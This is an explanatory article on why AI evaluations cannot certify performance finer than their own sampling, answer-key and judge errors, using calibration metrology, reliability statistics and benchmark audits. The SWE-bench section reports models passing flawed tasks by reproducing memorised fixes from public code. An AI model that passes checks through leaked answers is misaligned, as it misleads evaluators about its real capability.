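# Evaluator resolution limits: why a test cannot verify performance finer than its own error

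## What it takes for a test to verify a claim

An evaluator's resolution limit is the smallest difference in performance that a test can detect given its own errors. Developers and outside testers evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) systems by giving them tasks, marking the responses and reporting the share that are right. The tasks are a sample of those the system will face, some reference answers are wrong, and the people or models marking the responses make mistakes. A test result therefore cannot verify a claim that depends on a difference smaller than these errors allow it to detect. Engineers who calibrate gauges and voltmeters have worked with the same limit since the 1950s and have written rules for it. In AI, the limit matters most when a system performs as well as its graders or better.

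Suppose a company claims that its system answers medical questions correctly 99% of the time, and a buyer hires a physician to check. She judges right and wrong answers alike with 95% accuracy. If the claim is true, the system gets 990 of 1,000 answers right. The physician passes about 940 of those and fails the other 50 by mistake, and she catches nine or ten of the 10 wrong answers. The system scores about 94.1%, five points below its real accuracy. About five in six of the answers she marks wrong are right.

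With the same physician, a flawless system would score 95%, and a system that is right 98% of the time would score 93.2%. A buyer who knew the physician's error rate exactly could therefore calculate from a score of 94.1% that the system is right 99% of the time. But a one-point mistake about the physician's accuracy would change the result by more than the gap between a system that is right 99% of the time and a perfect one. The same 94.1% score would put the system's accuracy at 97.9% if the physician is really right 96% of the time, and at slightly more than 100% if she is right 94% of the time.

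### Where error enters an evaluation

An AI evaluation has four parts, and error can enter at each. The items are the tasks. A test of five hundred questions samples the far larger number that a system might meet, and another five hundred of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. The items may also be too easy, or unlike the work that people want the system to do. The answer key holds the reference answers, such as letters for a multiple-choice test or automatic checks for a programming task. If the key is wrong, a correct response can be marked wrong. The judge is the person, panel or model that decides whether a response is right, and judges can misread responses, get tired or have personal preferences. The score combines the marks into one number, which depends on the scoring rule. A system that gets one attempt per task will score lower than the same system scored on the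 best of five.

Metrologists, who study measurement, distinguish the quantity they want to know from the reading they get. The 2012 guide to conformity assessment from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) and its partner bodies treats the true value as something nobody observes. An inspector reads a micrometer and infers the length of the steel block between its jaws. For an AI system, the true value is its true accuracy, the share of tasks it actually gets right, and the reading is its measured score, the share the evaluation marks as right.

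The gap between them has two components. Sampling error comes from testing on a finite number of items, and it shrinks as testers add items. Systematic error stays the same however many items of the same kind they add. In the physician's case, chance alone would move the score by up to about 1.5 points either way with 1,000 answers and about 0.15 points with 100,000, but the distance from 94.1% to 99% would remain about five points. NASA's *Estimation and Evaluation of Measurement Decision Risk* (2010), a handbook for the agency's test and calibration work, calls this kind of systematic discrepancy bias and treats it as having its own uncertainty. Testers can subtract a known bias, but any uncertainty about its size remains in the result.

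A test's resolution is the smallest difference in performance it can reliably detect, either between two systems or between one system and a fixed threshold. Certifying a system means showing, at a stated confidence, that its true performance is at or above a stated level.

### Levels, comparisons and thresholds

How much a given error matters depends on what the tester wants to claim.

A level claim states that a system is right on at least a certain share of tasks, such as 99%. A food-additive rule that OIML uses as an example has the same form. It requires powdered sodium benzoate to have a purity of no less than 99.0%, and it leaves the upper limit unstated because purity cannot exceed 100%. Every error in the evaluation affects a level claim in full, because the claim involves no comparison in which shared errors could cancel.

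A comparison ("A beats B") can be verified with a less accurate judge. If the same physician marks two systems whose true accuracies are 99% and 98%, they score 94.1% and 93.2%. Both scores are almost 5 points too low, but the order is right and the gap only shrinks from 1 point to 0.9, because errors that affect both systems equally largely cancel. They don't cancel when the judge treats the systems differently, for instance because she prefers one system's writing style. The error in a comparison can then be as large as the error in a level.

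A threshold claim ("better than experts") compares the system's score with a human score, which, unlike the fixed number in a level claim, has to be measured and has its own error. If the system's score is uncertain by 1.5 points and the experts' score by 2 points, and the errors are independent, the difference between them is uncertain by 2.5 points. The claim also has no definite meaning until the tester says which experts, since a system may be better than the average annotator but worse than the best specialist in the same field.

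### The 4:1 rule in calibration

Calibration laboratories routinely check level claims, such as a manufacturer's claim that a voltmeter reads within certain limits of the true value. The laboratory tests this by comparing the meter with a better instrument. The permitted deviation is called the tolerance. The laboratory's own measurement has a standard uncertainty, u, which is the standard deviation of the values the quantity could have, given the reading. Laboratories usually report the expanded uncertainty, U = 2u, because if those values follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them lie within U of the reading.

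For a tolerance of plus or minus T and a test uncertainty of plus or minus U, the test uncertainty ratio is T divided by U. If a meter has a tolerance of plus or minus 1.0 millivolt and a laboratory checks it to within 0.25 millivolt, the ratio is 4:1, which is the conventional minimum.

The ratio is meant to limit false acceptance, in which the laboratory passes an item whose true value lies outside the tolerance. The 2006 American calibration standard ANSI/NCSL Z540.3 limits that risk directly by requiring the probability of false acceptance to stay below 2%. NASA explains that a laboratory may use the 4:1 ratio instead when it cannot practically compute the probability.

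The convention began as that kind of substitute. Morehouse's *NCSLI 2024 Decision Rules* (2024), a set of training slides from a calibration company, traces it to Hayes and Crandon of the US Navy in the mid-1950s, who built on statistical work that Eagle, and Grubbs and Coon, had published in 1954. SIMCO's *What the 4:1 Calibration Ratio Was Meant to Do*, another company's account, treats a Navy memorandum of 24 October 1955 by Jerry Hayes as the central document. The Navy needed reliable guided missiles from many contractors, but the risk calculations were too laborious for the computing of the day, so Hayes offered accuracy ratios that contractors could apply instead. The ratio entered the military standard MIL-STD-45662A in 1988 and the civilian ANSI/NCSL Z540-1 in 1994.

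Specialists now have a rather low opinion of the ratio. NASA describes it in its handbook as at best a crude tool that does not hold risk to any specified level, and sees little reason to keep it when any laboratory can compute the risk itself. NASA also points out that the Z540.3 definition covers only two-sided tolerances. A claim of "at least 99%" has one stated side, so an AI evaluator cannot simply borrow the number four. It is safer to borrow the underlying principle that a measurement must be finer, by a margin, than the tolerance it checks.

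The ratio also depends on how the laboratory calculates its uncertainty. In *The Guidelines for Expressing Measurement Uncertainties and the 4:1 Test Uncertainty Ratio*, Song (1997) described how American institutions changed their method in the 1990s. They had added the components of uncertainty and multiplied the sum by three, but they began instead to take the square root of the sum of squares and multiply by two. For a laboratory with two components of 3 and 4 microvolts and a tolerance of 40, the old method gives an uncertainty of 21 and a ratio of 1.9:1, while the new method gives 10 and 4:1. The laboratory now meets the 4:1 requirement with the same instruments. Song found that in many cases the calculated uncertainty fell by half or more, and he regarded the change as better knowledge of the uncertainty rather than better measurement. Anyone who reads an error bar on an AI score likewise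 needs to know which errors the testers counted and how they combined them.

### What a pass is worth

False acceptance also depends on the quality of the items tested. OIML gives the example of a factory that makes precision resistors, of which 90 in 100 meet the specification. The factory inspects them with a fast meter and sets its acceptance limits slightly inside the specification limits. On average, it ships 83 of the 90 good resistors and one of the ten bad ones. About 99% of the resistors it ships are therefore good, but so are 7 of the 16 it rejects.

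NASA distinguishes the probability that a tested item is bad and passes anyway, which is 1 in 100 for the resistors, from the probability that an item is bad given that it passed, which is 1 in 84. The two are close because most of the resistors were good before testing. If the makers of 100 AI systems all claim 99% accuracy but only ten systems reach it, a test that passes 90% of those ten and 5% of the other 90 would pass nine systems that meet the claim and four or five that don't. About a third of the systems that pass would then fall short of the claim, even though the test passes only one in twenty of such systems. According to NASA's handbook, the share of items that are good before testing is the largest single influence on the risk in many if not most cases, and nobody has a reliable figure for that share for a new AI system.

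### Guard bands

The simplest decision rule passes any reading inside the tolerance, with no allowance for measurement error. OIML calls this simple acceptance, or shared risk, and notes that for a reading right at the limit, the chance of a wrong decision is about 50%. Anyone who reports that a system "achieves 99%" because it scored 99.0% is applying the same rule.

The usual remedy is a guard band, a strip just inside the tolerance where the inspector rejects readings. The strip is usually as wide as the expanded uncertainty, so the inspector accepts only readings within T minus U. For example, if a machined part may deviate from its design length by 1.0 mm and the gauge has an expanded uncertainty of 0.25 mm (two standard uncertainties), the inspector accepts readings up to 0.75 mm from the design length. A part that reads 0.75 mm off could be 1.0 mm off or more only if the gauge understated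 the deviation by at least 0.25 mm. If the gauge's errors are normally distributed, the chance of such an error is 2.3%. The risk is smaller for readings closer to the design length.

A coarser gauge narrows the range of readings the inspector can accept. With an uncertainty of 0.5 mm, the inspector can accept measured deviations of up to 0.5 mm, but with an uncertainty of 0.8 mm, the limit falls to 0.2 mm. When U reaches T, only a reading of exactly zero deviation would qualify, so no practical measurement can get a part accepted, however good the part is.

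Good items start to fail well before that point. In *Evaluation of Guardbanding Methods for Calibration and Product Acceptance*, written for Sandia National Laboratories, Delker (2021) found that with the full guard band, false rejections can reach 50% at a test uncertainty ratio (TUR) of 1.5:1. He recommends less strict rules where they apply. One multiplies the tolerance by the square root of 1 − 1/TUR², which sets the acceptance limits at about 97% of the tolerance at 4:1. If 5% of incoming items are bad, this rule keeps false acceptance near 0.6%, with false rejections of 2% at 4:1 and 18% at 1.5:1. Another rule, by Dobbert, aims only to keep bad items that pass below 2% of all items tested. By its formula, the acceptance limits would still be about half of the tolerance at 1:1.

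The acceptance zone closes because of the strict rule, and a laboratory with other information can sometimes do better. An AI evaluator usually lacks that information. The gentler rules work with a two-sided tolerance, and Delker's risk figures for them assume normally distributed, unbiased errors. Delker concludes that when the limit is one-sided and nothing is known about the incoming items, the only option is to subtract the full uncertainty.

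The guard band can also lie beyond a limit, when the tester wants to be sure that someone has exceeded it. In OIML's example, police use a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should ticket only drivers whose reading is about 107 km/h or higher. Likewise, to show that a system is better than experts, its score has to exceed the experts' score by a margin that reflects the uncertainty in both, and a score just above theirs is weak evidence.

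### Certifying 99%

For a level claim, the tester adds the guard band to the stated level, so a system must score at least the level plus the uncertainty. Suppose an evaluation has an uncertainty of 1.5 points. To certify that a system is right at least 90% of the time, the tester needs a score of 91.5%. To certify 99%, the tester would need a score of 100.5%, which is impossible. The highest level this evaluation can certify is 98.5%, and only for a system with a perfect score.

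That impossibility depends on how much confidence the tester demands before certifying a claim. An expanded uncertainty of 1.5 points means a standard uncertainty of 0.75 points. If a system scores 100%, a normal distribution gives a 9% chance that its true accuracy is below 99%, and excluding accuracies above 100% raises that chance to about 18%. A perfect score is therefore decent evidence for the claim, but the risk of error is still well above the 2.3% that the guard band allows. This calculation also treats the uncertainty as fixed, whereas sampling error shrinks as scores approach 100%, so the exact requirement for a particular test depends on where its uncertainty comes from.

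That last point determines how accurate a system the physician in the opening case can help certify. Even a flawless system would score only 95% on her raw marks, so those marks alone can't show 99%. But guard bands apply to corrected readings, and OIML's guide assumes that the laboratory has already corrected for every significant systematic effect it recognizes. If the buyer does the same and collects enough answers to make sampling error negligible, certifying 99% for a flawless system requires knowing the physician's error rate to within about 0.9 percentage points. For a system that is right 99.5% of the time, the buyer has to know that rate to within about half a point. A judge who is wrong one time in twenty can therefore help certify a system that is wrong far less often, provided that the buyer knows her error rate that precisely and her errors are independent of the system's.

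A judge can sometimes certify a system more accurate than itself, because certification is limited only by the error that testers can neither average away nor correct. Testers can reduce sampling error by adding items, and they can subtract a known bias. The uncertainty about that bias remains, and it limits how fine a claim the evaluation can support.

Laboratories ordinarily reduce that uncertainty by checking an instrument against a more accurate one. NASA's handbook describes a hierarchy in which test systems check the finished product, calibration systems check the test systems, and primary standards stand at the top. According to the handbook, some products now have tolerances as tight as the best accuracy available at the top, or tighter. An evaluator whose AI system outperforms the best available experts has the same problem, because there is no better judge against which to measure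 the physician's error rate. Instrument makers can find some of an instrument's errors without a better instrument, but how many of their methods carry over to human and machine judges is an open question. The following sections test the thesis on one source of error at a time, beginning with the number of items.

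## How many test items a claim needs

Sampling error remains even with a perfect answer key and a judge who never makes a mistake. It is the best understood of the errors in an evaluation, and testers can estimate it before running the test, but many never report it. A review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), cited in *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), found that only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

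### The error bar on a score

If a system has a true accuracy of p and answers n independent questions, the standard error of its score is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. That is the standard deviation the scores would have if testers repeated the test many times with fresh questions. Testers don't know p, so they use the measured score in its place.

GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. A system that scores 96% gets 190 of them right, and its standard error is the square root of 0.96 × 0.04/198, or about 1.4 points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is about 2.7 points, so it runs from 93.3% to 98.7%.

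The interval estimates the system's average score on all questions like these 198. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide from the AI company Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar ones. The score already shows how the system did on these 198, but a buyer wants to know how it will do on new questions.

Because n is under a square root, halving the error bar takes four times as many questions. Asking each question several times is cheaper but helps less. Many AI systems answer the same question differently on different attempts, and Miller splits the variance of a score (the square of its standard error) into a part from the choice of questions and a part from this randomness in the answers. Repetition reduces only the second part. In his example, where the system's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1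 across questions, asking everything twice cuts the variance by a third and asking six times cuts it by five ninths, but no amount of repetition cuts it by more than two thirds. He advises against turning down the system's randomness setting, because this changes the system under test and, in another of his examples, triples the variance that comes from the questions.

### Why the usual formula fails on small tests

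The 1.96 rule relies on the average of many independent results approximately following a normal distribution (the central limit theorem). The approximation is poor when there are few questions or when scores are near 0% or 100%. If a system gets 20 out of 20 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, and therefore an interval of zero width, even though an imperfect system could also get all 20 right.

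Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated systems with known accuracies, gave them tests of 3 to 100 questions, and counted how often such intervals contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, and shorter tests did worse. The paper recommends Wilson's 1927 interval for proportions or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. For 20 right answers out of 20, both have a lower end of about 84%.

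Miller recommends the central limit theorem for tests with a large number of questions, so the disagreement is mostly about what number counts as large. Bowyer and colleagues set the minimum at a few hundred, which GPQA Diamond's 198 questions do not reach. For 190 right answers out of 198, the Wilson interval runs from 92.2% to 97.9%. Its lower end, the one that matters for certifying a level of performance, is a full point below that of the interval based on the central limit theorem.

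### Comparing two systems on the same questions

Suppose system A gets 190 of the 198 questions right and system B gets 184, a gap of 3 points. If the tester treats the two scores as independent and combines their errors by the sum of squares, the 95% interval for the gap is 3 points plus or minus 4.5. That interval includes zero, so B could be the better system.

Because both systems answered the same questions, a tester who has the individual results can estimate the difference between them more precisely. Miller recommends a paired comparison, which takes the difference between the systems on each question and calculates the standard error from those differences. Where both are right or both are wrong, the difference is zero. Suppose B missed all eight questions that A missed, and six more. The systems then disagree on only six questions, all in A's favor, and the interval shrinks to 3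 points plus or minus 2.4. If the two were equally good, a split that one-sided would happen about 3% of the time. If they had no mistakes in common, they would disagree on 22 questions, 14 to 8 in A's favor, and pairing would not narrow the interval.

A paired test therefore helps more when the systems tend to get the same questions wrong. Miller expects some of this overlap even between unrelated systems, and describes the gain as free. Pairing does require developers to publish results for each question, since nobody can reconstruct the pairs from two overall scores.

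### When questions come in groups

All of these formulas assume independent questions. But many tests include several questions about one passage or the same question in many languages, and a system that misreads a passage will tend to miss several questions at once. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that correcting for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, the correction raised the standard error by only 10%.

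Survey statisticians estimate this loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent questions. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) checked the formula against real results. One test was GSM-Symbolic, which generates variants of grade-school mathematics problems from templates by changing details such as the numbers. For the small mathematics model Qiu used, ρ was about 0.74, so the formula treats 100 problems from ten templates as equivalent to about 13 independent ones. Scores on such sets had a standard deviation of 9.2 points, against 2.7 points for sets of 100 problems from 100 templates. The loss was somewhat larger than the formula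 predicts, mainly because 100 templates already cover much of the small pool Qiu drew from.

Programming tasks fared better. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 software projects, and results within a project are only weakly correlated (a typical ρ is 0.034). But 40 tasks from two projects still gave only about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole set. Corrections calculated from the test results are also unreliable when there are very few groups. With two projects, 95% intervals contained the right value 53% of the time. With one project they never did, because a single project gives no information about how much projects differ. Qiu was able to correct most of these intervals by using an estimate of ρ from earlier results.

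### Why high performance costs more to resolve

To plan a comparison, a tester chooses two probabilities. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of declaring a difference between equally good systems. The power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a real difference. With those values, and without pairing, each system must answer about 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/d² items, where p₁ and p₂ are the true accuracies and d is the gap between them.

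| True accuracies | Items per system |
|---|---|
| 50% and 51% | 39,000 |
| 95% and 96% | 6,700 |
| 90% and 95% | 430 |
| 99% and 99.5% | 4,700 |
| 99.9% and 99.95% | 47,000 |
| 99.99% and 99.995% | 470,000 |

A one-point gap takes fewer test items to detect near the top of the scale than in the middle, because scores vary less there. But one point is a large difference near the top. Going from 95% to 96% removes a fifth of a system's errors, and going from 99% to 100% removes all of them. People who rely on a very accurate system care about how often it fails, so they would naturally ask whether a new version has, say, half the error rate of the old one. If the old version has a small error rate r, the formula for the number of items needed to detect that halving simplifies to about 47/r. When the error rate falls tenfold, detecting the next halving therefore takes ten times as many items.

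A paired comparison lowers these figures without changing the pattern. If the results of two systems at 95% and 96% have a correlation of 0.5, the requirement falls from 6,700 items to about 3,400. In Miller's example with two systems of middling ability, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. With 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, the smallest gap the test could reliably detect between those systems is 13.2 points, or 7.5 if each answers every question ten times. Scores near 100% vary less, but the detectable gap is still large. In an unpaired comparison on GPQA Diamond with one answer per question, a system with a true accuracy of 96% would have at least an 80% chance of showing a significant lead only if the other system's accuracy were about 88.5% or below.

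### Certifying a low failure rate

Certifying a success rate near 100% is simplest when the system makes no mistakes during the test. If it fails at a rate p, its chance of passing all n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate compatible with no failures, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After n trials with no failures, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

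A perfect score on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions bounds the error rate at 3/198, or 1.5%. It can't certify 99% accuracy, which would take about 300 questions without a mistake. Certifying a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. The total rises to about 47,000 trials if there is one failure and about 63,000 if there are two.

The system also has to be much better than the standard to have a fair chance of passing. A system that fails once in 20,000 trials, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure, compared with 74% for one that fails once in 100,000. Guard bands cause the same kind of false rejection in calibration, and in both cases the tester can reduce false rejections only by measuring more.

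### Software that almost never fails

Civil airliners are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

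In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long a similar test would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission runs for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before it fails. Running 10,000 copies side by side would still take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure, and a single failure is far too little data for a good estimate.

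Developers fix faults as they find them during testing, and reliability growth models use the lengthening intervals between failures to estimate how reliable the latest version is. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to a program whose failure rate per input had dropped from 98% to under 0.1% in six rounds of repair. According to the model, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and the last of them would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in data from a command-and-control system. Early on, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to failure that the testing had established, and later it was about 70 times. Returns diminish because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the remaining ones rarely cause any.

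Littlewood and Strigini also concluded that an observer with no prior opinion who sees a system run for t hours without failing should give it a one-half chance of running for another t hours without failing. To be even 50% confident that a system will run for a billion hours, the observer would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing.

### What driverless cars have shown so far

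Road safety illustrates these limits well because human drivers are already quite reliable per mile. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same formula as the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring a fatality rate at the human level to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries and crashes are far more common, at 77 and 190 reported per 100 million miles, and Kalra and Paddock thought a few million miles could be enough for those.

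When they wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Its successor, Waymo, passed one million miles without anyone behind the wheel in January 2023, according to *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (Waymo, 2023). By that December the total was above 7 million, and Waymo (2023) reported 85% fewer injury-causing crashes per mile and 57% fewer police-reported crashes than its human benchmarks. Those figures come from the company's own analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023). *The Safest Driver on the Road Isn't Human*, by the trade association NetChoice, has since put the total at 220.6 million miles.

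At the national rate in the RAND study, human drivers would have about 170 reported injuries over 220.6 million miles. A fleet with a fifth of that rate would have about 34. Chance alone can't plausibly explain a difference that large, so this many miles can support a claim that the fleet has far fewer injuries. The estimate of the improvement's size is less precise, because a count of 34 is uncertain by about a third either way. Kalra and Paddock warned that better cars would be harder to measure because they produce fewer failures to count.

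The same distance is slightly too short to show, at 95% confidence, that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers, even if they cause no deaths. Human drivers would cause about 2.4 deaths over that distance, and a fleet exactly as dangerous would have a 9% chance of causing none. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and with two, to about 580 million.

More driving won't remove the errors in the human figures, which Kalra and Paddock set aside by treating the human rate as exactly known. They cite a study suggesting that official statistics miss a quarter of injuries and 60% of crashes. On those estimates, the human crash rate is 382 per 100 million miles rather than 190, and a driverless fleet that matched human drivers exactly but logged every crash would appear to crash twice as often as they do. National averages also include motorcycles and heavy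 trucks, so a poorly chosen benchmark adds a systematic error.

### Evidence from outside the test

Calculations like RAND's treat the tester as knowing nothing about a car except its mileage. Critics find this unrealistic. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher who had revisited the RAND problem with colleagues argues that nobody would develop such a vehicle without many precautions. The researcher considers it more useful to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify.

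Prior confidence can replace many trials. Suppose an engineer is already 86% sure, from the design and earlier tests, that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials. In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, that belief is equivalent to 20,000 failure-free trials, so she needs only 10,000 more to become 95% sure. She must be able to justify the 86%, however, perhaps with a good record from similar products. If ten earlier systems from the same developer all met the standard, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it too. But somebody must have established through long testing or long use that those ten met it, and the new system must resemble them in the ways that matter. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software. For the most extreme requirements, prior confidence can't make up for a short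 test. In their example, an observer who wants to expect a million hours without failure, but will test for only a thousand, must already believe in the million hours before the test begins. The mailing-list author similarly concludes that strong claims about driverless cars remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on the confidence beforehand.

Evaluators can also need fewer trials if they count common, milder failures and extrapolate to rare, severe ones. American drivers have about 70 reported injuries for every death, so if a driverless fleet cuts injuries by four fifths, we might expect it to cut deaths by the same fraction. This assumes that the ratio is the same for driverless cars as for human drivers. A driverless car that avoids ordinary collisions but occasionally fails to recognize a pedestrian at speed would have a different ratio, and the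 difference would be hard to detect from its injury record.

Butler and Finelli give an example of how badly such an extrapolation can fail. Suppose three separately written programs control an aircraft by majority vote, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, any two will fail together only about once in ten billion hours. If some inputs are hard for all of them, two might fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure in either case, so the engineers could believe the first figure when the second was true. Knight and Leveson found some evidence for this worry when they ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

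### The price of more items

Testers can keep reducing sampling error by running more trials. This is easier for AI systems that answer questions than for cars and aircraft, because a developer can run thousands of trials in parallel, much faster than anyone would use the system. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, testers who need a tenth of a second per input could check a system that handles one input a day in 1.3 years, while a flight controller of the same reliability would take over a million years. They added that someone must also check whether each output is right, and that this often takes longer than producing it.

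For expert work, that last step accounts for most of the cost. Bowyer and colleagues cite CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students labelled and experienced attorneys reviewed. It cost an estimated $2 million or so, or about $3,900 per contract. At that rate, the 6,700 items needed to distinguish 95% from 96% would cost about $26 million, and the 30,000 needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would cost almost $120 million.

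## Errors in the answer key

Errors in the answer key are systematic, so testers can't reduce them by adding items of the same kind. The key error rate is the share of items whose reference answer is wrong or whose question has no single right answer. It limits what testers can certify from any score on the test, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

### How far a faulty key can move a score

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and its key is wrong on 30 of them. On the other 970, a response gets credit exactly when it is right, so the measured score and the true accuracy can differ only on the 30. A system that scores 960 may have answered all 30 correctly without getting credit, so that it was right 990 times. It may also have given the key's wrong answer on all 30, so that it was right only 930 times. If s is the measured score as a fraction, a is the true accuracy on these questions and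 e is the key's error rate, then a lies between s − e and s + e. Sampling error adds to this uncertainty.

A tester who knows nothing else about the errors can therefore certify only s − e. Even if a system scores 100%, the tester can certify no more than 1 − e, or 97% in this example. If each of the 30 questions has only one right answer and the key gives a wrong one, a system that matches the key on all 1,000 questions must have answered those 30 wrongly, while a flawless system would score 970. Matching the key on an ambiguous question is not necessarily an error, because the key's answer may be as good as any other.

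### How precisely testers need to know the key error rate

Testers can do better than this bound if they know how the errors affect the system's score. A simple assumption is that a faulty item never earns credit and that the system answers faulty items as accurately as sound ones. The system then earns credit only for its right answers to sound items, so s = a(1 − e), or a = s/(1 − e).

If a system scores 94.05% and the key error rate is 5%, its true accuracy is 99%. If the rate is 3%, its true accuracy is about 97%. A rate of 7% would give an impossible accuracy of 101%, so either the rate is lower or the system earned credit on some faulty items. As with the physician's error rate, misjudging the key error rate by one point changes the calculated accuracy by about one point.

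If the answer key's error rate is around 5%, reviewers would have to check a random sample of about 1,800 items to estimate it to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, and about 7,300 to estimate it to within half a point. Many tests have only a few hundred questions, so reviewers can check them all. They can then repair or remove the faulty items, but their own mistakes remain, and every item they remove increases the sampling error.

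As a system improves, key errors also make up a growing share of its apparent failures. Under the same assumption, the share of rejected answers that are correct is ae/(1 − a + ae). With a key error rate of 5%, this share is about 5% for a system that is right half the time, 31% for one that is right 90% of the time, and 83% for one that is right 99% of the time.

### Label errors in older tests

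Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. They flagged items where a trained model's predictions conflicted with the label, then showed each flagged item to five crowd workers, except in the two largest collections, where they checked only a sample. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers supported it. About half of the flagged labels were wrong.

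On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches. For the image-recognition test ImageNet, it was 5.8%. These figures are minimums because the workers checked only the items that the software had flagged. Many of the faulty items had no simple correction. Of the 2,916 errors in ImageNet, the workers agreed on a different single label for only 1,428. For the rest, they either thought that both labels or neither fitted, or did not reach a majority.

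Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels did not change how the models ranked. But on the mislabelled items, larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones and matched the corrected labels less often, probably because they had learned the labellers' habits from training data with similar mistakes. Wrong answers that match the wrong labels are marked correct, so the formula s/(1 − e) overstates such a model's accuracy.

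### Programming tests and scores above the limit

The answer key in the programming test SWE-bench Verified consists of automatic checks. Three engineers vetted each task before the test was released in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 49 of the flawed tasks, the checks required details that a correct solution need not have. For example, one set of checks looks for a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the task description. In another 26, the checks tested features missing from the description.

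The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the test's 500 tasks. The true share could be higher, because the engineers reviewed only 138 tasks. The Decoder's news report *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly applied the 59.4% flaw rate among those 138 to the whole test. A system that fails all 82 flawed tasks can score at most 83.6%, and the best score when OpenAI published its audit was 80.9%.

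A model trained on the answers can pass a flawed task that good programmers who had not seen them would fail. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task require a parameter, "edit_only", that the task description does not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that later versions of the software had introduced this parameter. The tasks come from public code, and every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some of them.

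OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the test's 731 public tasks. A researcher working with AI agents confirmed that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks, while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Although both reviews covered the same flagged tasks, their estimates of the key error rate differ by almost seven percentage points. By the simple formula, a score of 60% would correspond to a true accuracy of 83% on the lower estimate and 91% on the higher one.

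The best pass rate had already reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, which is more than the number of sound tasks on either estimate. The best system must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks the agents counted as broken, or 105 of the 249 the engineers did. A score above 1 − e can mean that the answers leaked, that the system makes the same mistakes or unstated assumptions as the people who wrote the key, or that the reviewers overestimated e. Checks that are too lax also contribute. OpenAI found incomplete checks in 4.1% of tasks in the agent review and 9.4% in the engineers' review. Even if the best system passed all of those, it also passed at least 26 tasks with other flaws by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers', and the pass rate doesn't show how.

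### How a corrected key changed FrontierMath

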